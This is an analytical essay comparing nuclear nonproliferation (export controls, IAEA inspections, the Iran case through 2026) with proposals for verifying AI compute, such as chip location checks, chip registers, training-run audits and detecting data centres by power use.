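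*Location verification* would let the chip supply some of this evidence. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the question left:

distance ≤ 150 × t kilometres

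A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,500 km. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. An owner could delay the reply but not make it arrive sooner. The method works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip and there are trusted servers reasonably close to where chips are supposed to be.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could show customers where their chips were, but the software was optional and smugglers would not use it. Mandatory checks might drive away honest buyers as well as smugglers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Other governments may also dislike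 hardware that reports to a foreign company.

Still, location verification would be an advantage over nuclear controls. Once a centrifuge part left the factory, its maker had no way to learn where it went. An AI chip normally runs in a data centre with a network connection, and if it stops responding, investigators have a reason to visit. Location verification would not cover the millions of chips already sold without it, unless the manufacturer can add it through software.

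### Computing that crosses a border without the chips

A chip can be where its licence says and still serve a customer who could not have bought it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on models. The developer sends data and instructions over the internet and downloads the finished weights, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

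When a country buys enrichment from a foreign plant, the uranium has to be shipped there and back, which gives inspectors and border officials something to count. Rented computing has no physical product to count. American export law was written for goods and technology, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export. In May 2025 it warned that a company may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will use rented chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department wider powers over remote access.

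Renting chips is in one way easier to stop than smuggling them, because the owner of the data centre keeps the chips, knows who pays for them and can end the service in minutes. The sellers in Dubai could not shut down Iran's centrifuges after delivery. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. But a Chinese developer can rent from a company that isn't American, and can do it through a subsidiary, so a rule on customer checks would need the support of the countries where the data centres are.

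The spread of model weights is harder to police. A developer can rent a data centre for months to train a model, then download the weights and close the account, after which no provider can control the model. Theft leaves even less evidence, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place.

### Whether every state should have a duty to act

The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could agree on common rules, but smuggled chips mostly pass through other countries, and data centres for rent can be almost anywhere. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that it was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it does enforce multilateral ones. That month it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors in Khan's time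 also had to rely on lesser charges under their own laws.

Malaysia shows how a universal duty could fill this gap. Its controls were so weak in 2003 that much of what Tahir did there was legal. In 2010 it passed a Strategic Trade Act, partly to meet its obligations under Resolution 1540. Time still judged Malaysia's laws not much stricter in 2011. But in July 2025 Malaysia used the act to require permits for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips. American pressure probably explains the timing, but the government could respond without waiting for parliament because the act already existed.

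Laws alone would not be enough. Germany and South Africa had laws against what Khan's suppliers did, yet their prosecutors struggled to get witnesses and evidence from abroad. Albright and colleagues want better coordinated prosecutions as well as universal export controls on nuclear goods. An agreement on similar controls for AI should oblige states to share evidence and make witnesses available.

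The greatest obstacle is China's veto in the Security Council. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously because all five permanent members feared weapons of mass destruction in private hands. China would not vote to make states keep chips out of China. But it might accept rules against private crimes that also threaten it, such as stealing model weights or renting large amounts of computing power to customers who hide their identity. In one of the worst cases, Resolution 1540 already applies, since it requires states to outlaw the private development of biological weapons, with or without AI.

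A universal rule would also partly address the complaint that suppliers run a cartel, because it would bind exporters and importers alike. But it would take effect slowly. Twelve years after Resolution 1540, 17 states had not filed a first report. The best open-weight models match the leading ones within six or seven months, so a universal rule would be too slow to contain a particular model. It is better suited to data centres, which stay in one place for years, and the companies that run them, which keep records of their customers.

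## Inspecting for activity that nobody declared

Customs officers can stop a crate of centrifuge parts, but finding centrifuges already running at an undeclared site is a job for inspectors. Until the 1990s, the IAEA's inspectors had neither the information nor the access to look for such sites.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Comprehensive safeguards start from a state's own list of its nuclear material and sites. Inspectors measure the listed material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They want to notice quickly if a *significant quantity* disappears, which for HEU means an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The method is thorough at listed sites, but a workshop that makes centrifuges holds no uranium, so a state didn't have to list it. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points.

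Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists worked secretly on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Wood and colleagues write that Iraq started its centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and tested a modified Urenco machine days before the Gulf War began in January 1991. At an event summarised in the Wilson Center's *The History of the Gas Centrifuge and Its Role in Nuclear Proliferation*, David Albright said that only the war, not inspectors or export controls, brought this programme to light.

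The old agreements allowed the IAEA to request a "special inspection" at an unlisted place, but a request amounted to a public accusation. The agency requested one in North Korea in 1993, after laboratory analysis showed that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear analyst who also spoke at the Wilson Center, said that until the mid-1990s most Western experts wrongly thought centrifuges were too complex for developing countries, so few people were looking for them. Union Carbide's analysts had told the US government otherwise in 1960.

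### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board first used powers it already had. States had been allowed to submit a new plant's design as late as 180 days before uranium arrived there. From 1992 the board asked for the design as soon as a government decided to build. Wider powers needed each state's consent, so in May 1997 the board approved a model text that states could add to their existing agreements. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the text aims to give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

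A state that accepts the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional* (1998) must describe its whole nuclear industry, including the parts that hold no uranium. It declares its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, every building on a nuclear site and its plans for the next ten years. It must also report where anyone makes centrifuge rotors or assembles centrifuges, and on what scale. Every three months it reports its exports of trigger-list equipment, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. The agency can therefore learn of a purchase that the buyer's government hides, unless the seller's government hides it too.

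The protocol also gives inspectors *complementary access* at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site to check that nobody is hiding anything. Elsewhere they usually need an unresolved question, such as a mismatch between a declaration and a satellite image. Under *managed access*, the host government may screen off commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still do their check.

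Inspectors may also take environmental samples at any location the agency names. They wipe a cotton cloth over walls and equipment and send it to a laboratory, which can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle. Uranium dust is very hard to remove, so a sample can reveal enrichment years after the machines have gone. If a government can't provide access to the exact spot, it must try to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means. Inspectors can't sample air or soil across a whole region unless the board approves the technique, so in practice they need to know which location to sample.

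Analysts combine all this with trade data and satellite pictures to judge the country as a whole. For a state without the protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. For a state with it, the agency may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material did. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others. The agency could not reach it for Ukraine, through no fault of Ukraine's, because the war keeps inspectors away from some of the material there.

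The agency does this work with modest resources. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### The states that stay outside

The protocol is voluntary and spread slowly. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Australia signed in September 1997 and brought it into force within three months. Armenia signed the same month but didn't bring it into force until 2004. Algeria signed in 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

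In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with the protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, bringing the total to 146. Six of these states, India and the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, accept much less inspection than the others. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024.

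Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not even signed by then. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to its NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also guards its centrifuge technology, and in 2004 it put up screens to hide the machines from inspectors. Argentina and Brazil point out that they already inspect each other through a joint agency founded in 1991. Egypt objects to accepting more inspection while Israel remains outside the NPT.

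These reasons have little to do with hiding a bomb programme, but the absences still matter because Argentina, Brazil and Iran have all built enrichment plants. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a normal condition for buying enrichment equipment, then accepted the Argentine-Brazilian arrangement as an alternative. That put little pressure on countries that could already enrich uranium.

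### Inspecting Iran, from 2003 to 2026

Iran's enrichment programme was more than 15 years old when opponents of the government revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002. Iran told inspectors that it had never enriched uranium. In 2003 the inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in swipe samples from Natanz and from a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples. These findings led Iran to admit that it had carried out small enrichment tests in 1999 and 2002. It said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand foreign parts. In 2005 a comparison with components from Pakistan largely supported this, which helped to clear Iran of the more serious suspicion that it had made the highly enriched uranium itself.

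Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It has applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods totaling about seven years.

| Period | Terms of inspection | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Protocol applied voluntarily | Declared sites, workshops and some suspect locations |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Older safeguards only | Declared sites |
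| January 2016 to February 2021 | Protocol, plus extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and some suspect locations |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Older safeguards only | Declared sites, but not the centrifuge workshops |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Partial cooperation after the first attacks | Many undamaged sites |
| Since February 2026 | Almost none in practice | The Bushehr power plant |

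Inspectors could still watch Natanz without the protocol, but they learned of a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, only in September 2009. Western intelligence agencies already knew about it, and Iran told the IAEA days before Western governments made it public. The protocol let inspectors follow up intelligence about old, undeclared locations, and they detected nuclear material at some of them, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board.

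The nuclear deal gave inspectors their best view of Iran because it let them follow centrifuges from the workshop onwards. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021, according to a timeline from ABC 17 News, Iran gave notice that it would stop the additional monitoring. Since then the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran makes or where they go, which makes a secret plant harder to find.

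After the bombing of June 2025, inspectors lost track of the uranium as well. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the attacks, and the agency can't say how much remains or where it is. Satellite images show regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but the agency can't tell from them what the vehicles are carrying.

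Sources disagree about how much access inspectors had after the bombing. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its board that they had already returned to many undamaged facilities. But Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, writes that they have visited only Bushehr since June 2025. That description fits the period since 28 February 2026, when new American and Israeli attacks again halted inspections. The agency doesn't know exactly where the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan is.

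In November 2026 Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president kept threatening its nuclear facilities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Whatever Iran's motive, a government that expects an attack has a reason not to disclose where its uranium is.

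The missing stockpile also makes a hidden plant easier to build. By the separative-work formula, enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only one or two per cent of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. A plant about a fiftieth the size of Kemp's cafeteria-sized one could therefore turn Iran's stock into enough material for one bomb a year.

### Why inspectors still need a tip

Wood and colleagues showed that a centrifuge plant uses too little power and leaks too little gas to be found from a distance. Swipe samples are extremely sensitive, but inspectors first have to know which building to sample. Opponents of the Iranian government publicly named Natanz, and Western intelligence found Fordow. North Korea revealed its own plant in 2010, the year after it expelled inspectors.

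Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. Comprehensive safeguards combined with the protocol have had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and that count would omit any secret plant that went undetected. Governments planning to cheat can also decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did. The record shows that inspectors with good access can confirm a suspicion, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could find a small plant without help from spies, defectors or customs records.

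### Declaring chips and checking what they computed

An inspection system for AI would need a list of advanced chips and the data centres that hold them, visits to check the list, and a way to find out what the chips had computed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that tracks chips from the factory to their users, backed by audits. The register is the easiest part, because few companies make the chips, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

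Baker argued in 2023 that the rest could be manageable too. Governments had allowed inspectors near sensitive sites before, and the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards. Baker's optimism depended on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly later.

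Three years on, much of the engineering remains undone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 methods by how ready they were. Five of them would help inspectors see what chips are doing:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours, power and network use by each customer | Usable now, but misses privately owned machines |
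| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a customer is training a model | 95% accurate with cooperative users, untested against determined evasion |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Needs coordination between companies |
| Power monitoring | Large computing sites | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research, no working prototype |

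Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of at least 400 in that time. By the time secure counters are widespread, they could be suited to training runs far larger than the ones inspectors need to find.

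Hardware may not need to be perfectly secure. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, and the IAEA uses seals for the same purpose. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, even though seals don't stop anyone from opening a container. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

Governments have begun Baker's other preparation by passing laws with compute thresholds, but Ansari points out that these laws rely on figures reported by developers. Nobody independently checks whether the figures are accurate or whether a developer has left out a training run. Nuclear safeguards at least began with inspectors who measured the declared material.

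### What could replace the swipe sample

Uranium particles are good evidence because the operator leaves them unintentionally, can't easily remove them and can't disguise them. Computation leaves no such residue on a data centre's walls. A developer can move a finished model to another country and wipe the machines that trained it, and an inspector who arrived the next day would find ordinary chips.

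The nearest technical substitute is a record that the chip makes for itself. Baker builds on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips store fingerprints of a model's weights at intervals during training. The developer later gives inspectors a full account of the training run, and they repeat parts of the calculation to see whether the fingerprints match. If a developer has used a share f of its chips for a secret run, and inspectors examine n chips chosen at random, their chance of picking at least one of those chips is:

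chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one chip in a hundred is misused, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is misused. Inspectors could therefore police an enormous data centre by checking a small sample of its chips. But they can sample only the chips on their list, so they would miss any that had been smuggled out of the system. Iraq exposed the same weakness in the old nuclear safeguards.

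A published model may also give inspectors reason to suspect an undeclared training run if it performs much better than its developer's declared compute should allow. But a better method or distillation could explain the performance just as easily, and estimates of efficiency gains are too uncertain to tell these explanations apart. A developer can also avoid this check entirely by keeping its model secret.

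Records held by outside parties look more promising than anything inside the data centre. The chip manufacturer has records of how many chips it sold, and the electricity company has records of how much power it delivered. A data centre's owner can falsify its own logs but would need help to change those companies' records. The Additional Protocol applies the same principle by letting inspectors compare an exporter's report with the importer's. AI inspectors would probably have to rely on such comparisons in many cases where nuclear inspectors would take swipe samples.

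### How small a training site can be

Electricity use is the obvious sign to look for from outside. A room full of AI servers uses roughly as much electricity per square metre as an old gaseous diffusion plant. Centrifuges use much less, so AI inspectors start with an advantage over inspectors looking for centrifuges. Ansari notes that infrared cameras can detect undeclared data centres by their heat. How long the advantage lasts depends on the size of the training run.

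The number of chips needed for a run of C operations is C divided by the useful operations each chip performs in the time available. In practice, an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. For a run lasting 90 days, that gives:

| Training compute | H100 chips | Power | Similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Nearly 40,000 American homes |
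| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | A large hospital |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 450 kilowatts | Two supermarkets |
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 | 45 kilowatts | Nearly 40 homes |

On these assumptions, a site stops standing out once the training run falls to around 10²⁵ FLOP, because many factories and ordinary data centres use several megawatts. The boundary isn't sharp, because an operator who can wait a year needs only a quarter of the power, and newer chips do more with each watt. Splitting the run between ten buildings would also make each one less conspicuous. The training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, fits this estimate. It took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP on older chips, and Ansari puts its consumption at 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts.

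A larger run is easier to notice, but inspectors outside the data centre still can't tell what it is. Power use alone doesn't distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection would raise false alarms. Epoch AI's satellite estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger data centre has a range about 100,000 H100 equivalents wide. Three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could fit within that range, even though the building's location is known.

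As training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to find smaller sites. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and inspectors can reliably spot the 45-megawatt site that trains it. After three years, the same capability would need about 11 megawatts if efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year, 1.7 megawatts if it tripled each year, and 45 kilowatts if it grew tenfold each year. The 45-kilowatt site would have 32 chips and fit in a single room. Someone who starts from a downloaded model and only needs to train it further could use an even smaller site, just as a state that already has 60% enriched uranium needs a much smaller plant to reach weapons grade.

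Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose lowering the legal threshold as methods improve. This keeps the rule up to date but doesn't help inspectors find the smaller sites it then covers. Inspecting for enrichment is easier in this respect, because the separative work needed to make a bomb's worth of HEU doesn't fall as methods improve.

Inspection therefore works much better for an agreement about the most powerful models than for one about a fixed dangerous ability. The largest training runs keep growing, and nobody can hide the power lines for a site the size of Colossus 2. An agreement about a fixed ability might work for a few years, but then inspectors would depend on the chip register and on tips from employees, as the IAEA depends on intelligence services.

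### What a government gives away by letting inspectors in

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government would accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

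Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare chip records with the list of chips and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy. Neither country would have to stop training, so the agreement would give each only warning of what the other was doing. But the logs that prove a run was legal might also reveal how a company trains its models and how far ahead it is. Better AI tools for analysing the logs would make it easier both to catch cheating and to infer secrets. Daley worries most that solving one verification problem can make another worse.

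Iran has raised a version of the same objection. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran told the IAEA that nobody must disclose or misuse what inspectors learn. The complaint suits a government that is refusing inspections, but it isn't absurd when other countries are bombing the sites on the list. A list of a country's most important data centres could also help an enemy.

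This makes Baker's comparison with the Cold War less reassuring. The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed their bases because each got the same information in return. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) warn that people who work on AI often confuse this mutual checking with the IAEA's job of ensuring that a country's civilian programme stays civilian. An American-Chinese agreement could offer an equal exchange, but a worldwide agency that inspected everyone else's data centres on behalf of the leading AI countries could not. Such an agency would probably meet the objections that Brazil and Egypt make to the Additional Protocol.

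Panda and McKeon expect politics to be a greater obstacle than technology, as it was in the nuclear case. They also advise against designing verification around the worst imaginable violation. That advice is easier to follow in an agreement like Daley's, where missing one training run would delay the warning. If a single hidden run could produce a model capable of mass harm, governments would want much stronger proof of compliance than current methods can provide.

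Baker recommends starting with a limited system because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's history supports this, but it also shows the problem with leaving out the right to look for undeclared sites. The agency gained that right six years after the Gulf War, and only in states that agreed to it. Almost three decades later, it still lacks that right in Iran. An AI agreement could begin with few inspections and a high compute threshold, and still include short-notice access to unlisted sites from the first day.

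## Working on motives when technology can no longer be withheld

Inspectors can check a government that lets them in, but most governments that could have built a bomb never tried to build one secretly. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Carl Robichaud of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy describes in Asterisk the secret Pentagon study behind that warning, which predicted that eight more countries would have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them, and the other four never built any.

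The forecasters misjudged what countries would choose more than what they could do. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have at some time had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, and only ten that obtained weapons. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 capable states up to 2012. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to. He was generalising from very few cases, and about two thirds of the states that have had the capability have not made a bomb.

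### Why capable states held back

Kemp concludes from his centrifuge histories that institutions built to control technology are no longer adequate, and that governments should return to working on motives. He told MIT News that if a state wants the bomb because it feels threatened, others should try to reduce the threat. If it wants status, they should make sure that a leader who seeks the bomb is "vilified, instead of worshipped". He cites chemical weapons as an encouraging precedent, arguing that the world shunned the few dictators who built them and that their regimes collapsed. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept huge chemical arsenals for decades without becoming outcasts, and Saddam Hussein fell to an invasion years after inspectors had destroyed most of his chemical weapons.

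Alliances are the most concrete explanation for restraint. Robichaud describes them as a transaction in which Washington or Moscow offered protection and the ally gave up its nuclear ambitions. Trade may have a similar effect. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders whose supporters depend on exports and foreign investment avoid seeking nuclear weapons because doing so would put both at risk. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that even a civilian nuclear industry can restrain a state. The industry adds technical capacity, but it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

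Treaties and norms help because much of the demand for bombs comes from fear of the neighbours' bombs. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, so each could hold back knowing that the others had promised to do the same. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced a bomb while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. This is true of North Korea only because it withdrew in 2003, three years before its first test. Jenkins, who also treats North Korea as a non-party, counts nine NPT parties known or suspected to have worked on nuclear projects in secret, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave up well short of a weapon.

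Defenders of supply controls reply that these political restraints took years to develop and that the controls gave them time to do so. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance, and the deal collapsed in 1976. Washington had time to apply this pressure because the plant had to come from abroad. Montgomery similarly argues that, for Khan's customers, early exposure made settlements possible while their programmes were still small.

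Argentina and Brazil fit Kemp's view better. Both learned to enrich uranium in the 1980s despite the suppliers' restrictions, and neither built a bomb. Civilian governments replaced military ones, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the countries set up their joint inspectorate. Montgomery thinks neither had a clear motive to go further. Controls may have slowed them, but they stopped for political reasons. Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls. Jenkins reads him as wanting to rebalance policy, because a determined state will eventually overcome them.

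### What statistical studies can show

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, offers the strongest statistical case for controlling supply. He studied 156 states from 1945 to 2000 and recorded which of them had received "sensitive" help from another state. This meant help with weapon design, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve states qualified. He then used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a state's risk of acquiring the bomb at any given time:

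multiplier = e^β

In Kroenig's model, with other influences held constant, the risk of acquiring the bomb is about eight times as high for states that received sensitive nuclear help as for those that did not (a fitted coefficient, β, of 2.093). Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes, the risk is about four times as high for those that received help. Kroenig also matched states that received help with otherwise similar states that did not, and found an even larger effect. He concludes that the spread of the bomb depends mainly on which states can get it, and much less on which states want it.

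The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28 times. Only nine states acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received help. The average risk was also tiny. Nine acquisitions in about 5,900 country-years is one for every 650, so eight times that risk is still little more than 1% a year. Help can therefore matter a great deal even though most capable states never build a bomb.

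Kroenig's results give only modest support to theories about motives. States in a defence pact with a nuclear power had about a sixth of the risk of other states, but this result is only weakly significant and fades among states that already had weapons programmes. Trade made no detectable difference, which counts against Solingen and part of Kemp's explanation.

However, states didn't receive nuclear help or form alliances at random. Kroenig's other work finds that states tend to help states that share an enemy with them, and a state with a dangerous enemy is also likely to want the bomb badly. He matched states on wealth, rivalries and alliances, but nobody can measure how much a government wanted a weapon. His study covers help with plutonium plants and bomb designs as well as enrichment, so it doesn't measure the effect of centrifuge sales alone.

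Studies of the NPT have the same problem in reverse, because a state that never wanted the bomb loses nothing by signing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 earlier studies linked membership with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no link. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. In that comparison, the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

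This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, and hidden differences between the two groups would have to be large to reverse the result. But governments that want a bomb conceal their intentions, so such differences are quite possible. CSIS concludes that statistics may never settle the question. The result also doesn't show that motives matter more than supply, because membership brings inspections and export conditions along with the promise not to build weapons.

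Petrovics (2018) used more than 8,000 country-year observations from 1945 to 2012 to compare the policies that governments use against existing nuclear programmes. *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* found that reducing a state's demand for weapons works better than reducing its capability, and that the most common forms of coercion are more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. Governments tend to coerce the most determined states, which makes coercion look less effective than it is. Still, the finding is a reason to ask how a threatened government will respond once it has lost its equipment.

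### Settlements, sabotage and bombing

| Measure | What it delayed | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Libya's settlement, 2003 | Ended the programme | The copies of centrifuge and bomb designs held by the Khan network |
| Stuxnet, around 2009–10 | Broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Iran's ability to make replacements, which it did within months |
| Iran's agreement, 2015 | Raised breakout time from two or three months to about a year, until Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 | The experience of Iran's engineers |
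| Bombing of Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well | The stock of enriched uranium and the knowledge of how to build centrifuges |

Libya gave up the most, although it had the least to give up. The Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* notes that Libya's centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. The bargain suited Gaddafi because he wanted to end his isolation and had no working cascade. Montgomery cites a suggestion that the programme may have been partly a bargaining chip. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for assurances, is a similar warning. Kemp said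 in 2014 that events of this kind could lead states to reconsider the value of the bomb.

Iran's 2015 agreement dealt with a much more advanced programme. Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67% and cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. Other governments lifted sanctions in return. Breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile, and the agreement limited both. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran kept to the limits for about another year. Many of the limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years. Supporters hoped that trade would have changed what Iran wanted by then, but the agreement didn't last long enough for anyone to find out.

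Sabotage caused a shorter delay and may have provoked Iran. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut the power at Natanz. Within days Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. After Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981, Iraq had also changed course, spending the next ten years secretly trying several ways to enrich uranium.

The bombing in June 2025 did far more damage than sabotage had. Reuters reports that it destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the one declared at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on 13 June, the day the attack began. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Nobody can check either figure without inspectors in Iran. The 2015 agreement had delayed the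 programme by several years and also let the world see what Iran was doing.

### Iran at the end of 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 again hit nuclear sites, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June under which Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil immediately. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended the war. But Politico, as summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026), was still writing in October about proposals to end a "seven-month war", and Trump was still threatening to "blow them up".

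By November neither side was in a hurry to negotiate. Iran's foreign minister said he saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the memorandum, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. Iran told the IAEA that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA asked for "incremental steps" in the meantime (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

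Economic pressure has weakened too. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, but a year later Russia and China ended the mandate for monitoring them independently, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026). Iran's uninspected stock of uranium enriched to 60% could yield about ten bombs if it is all still there and Iran enriches it further. After two wars, Iran has fewer centrifuges but probably still has most of its uranium, and it has a stronger reason to want a weapon.

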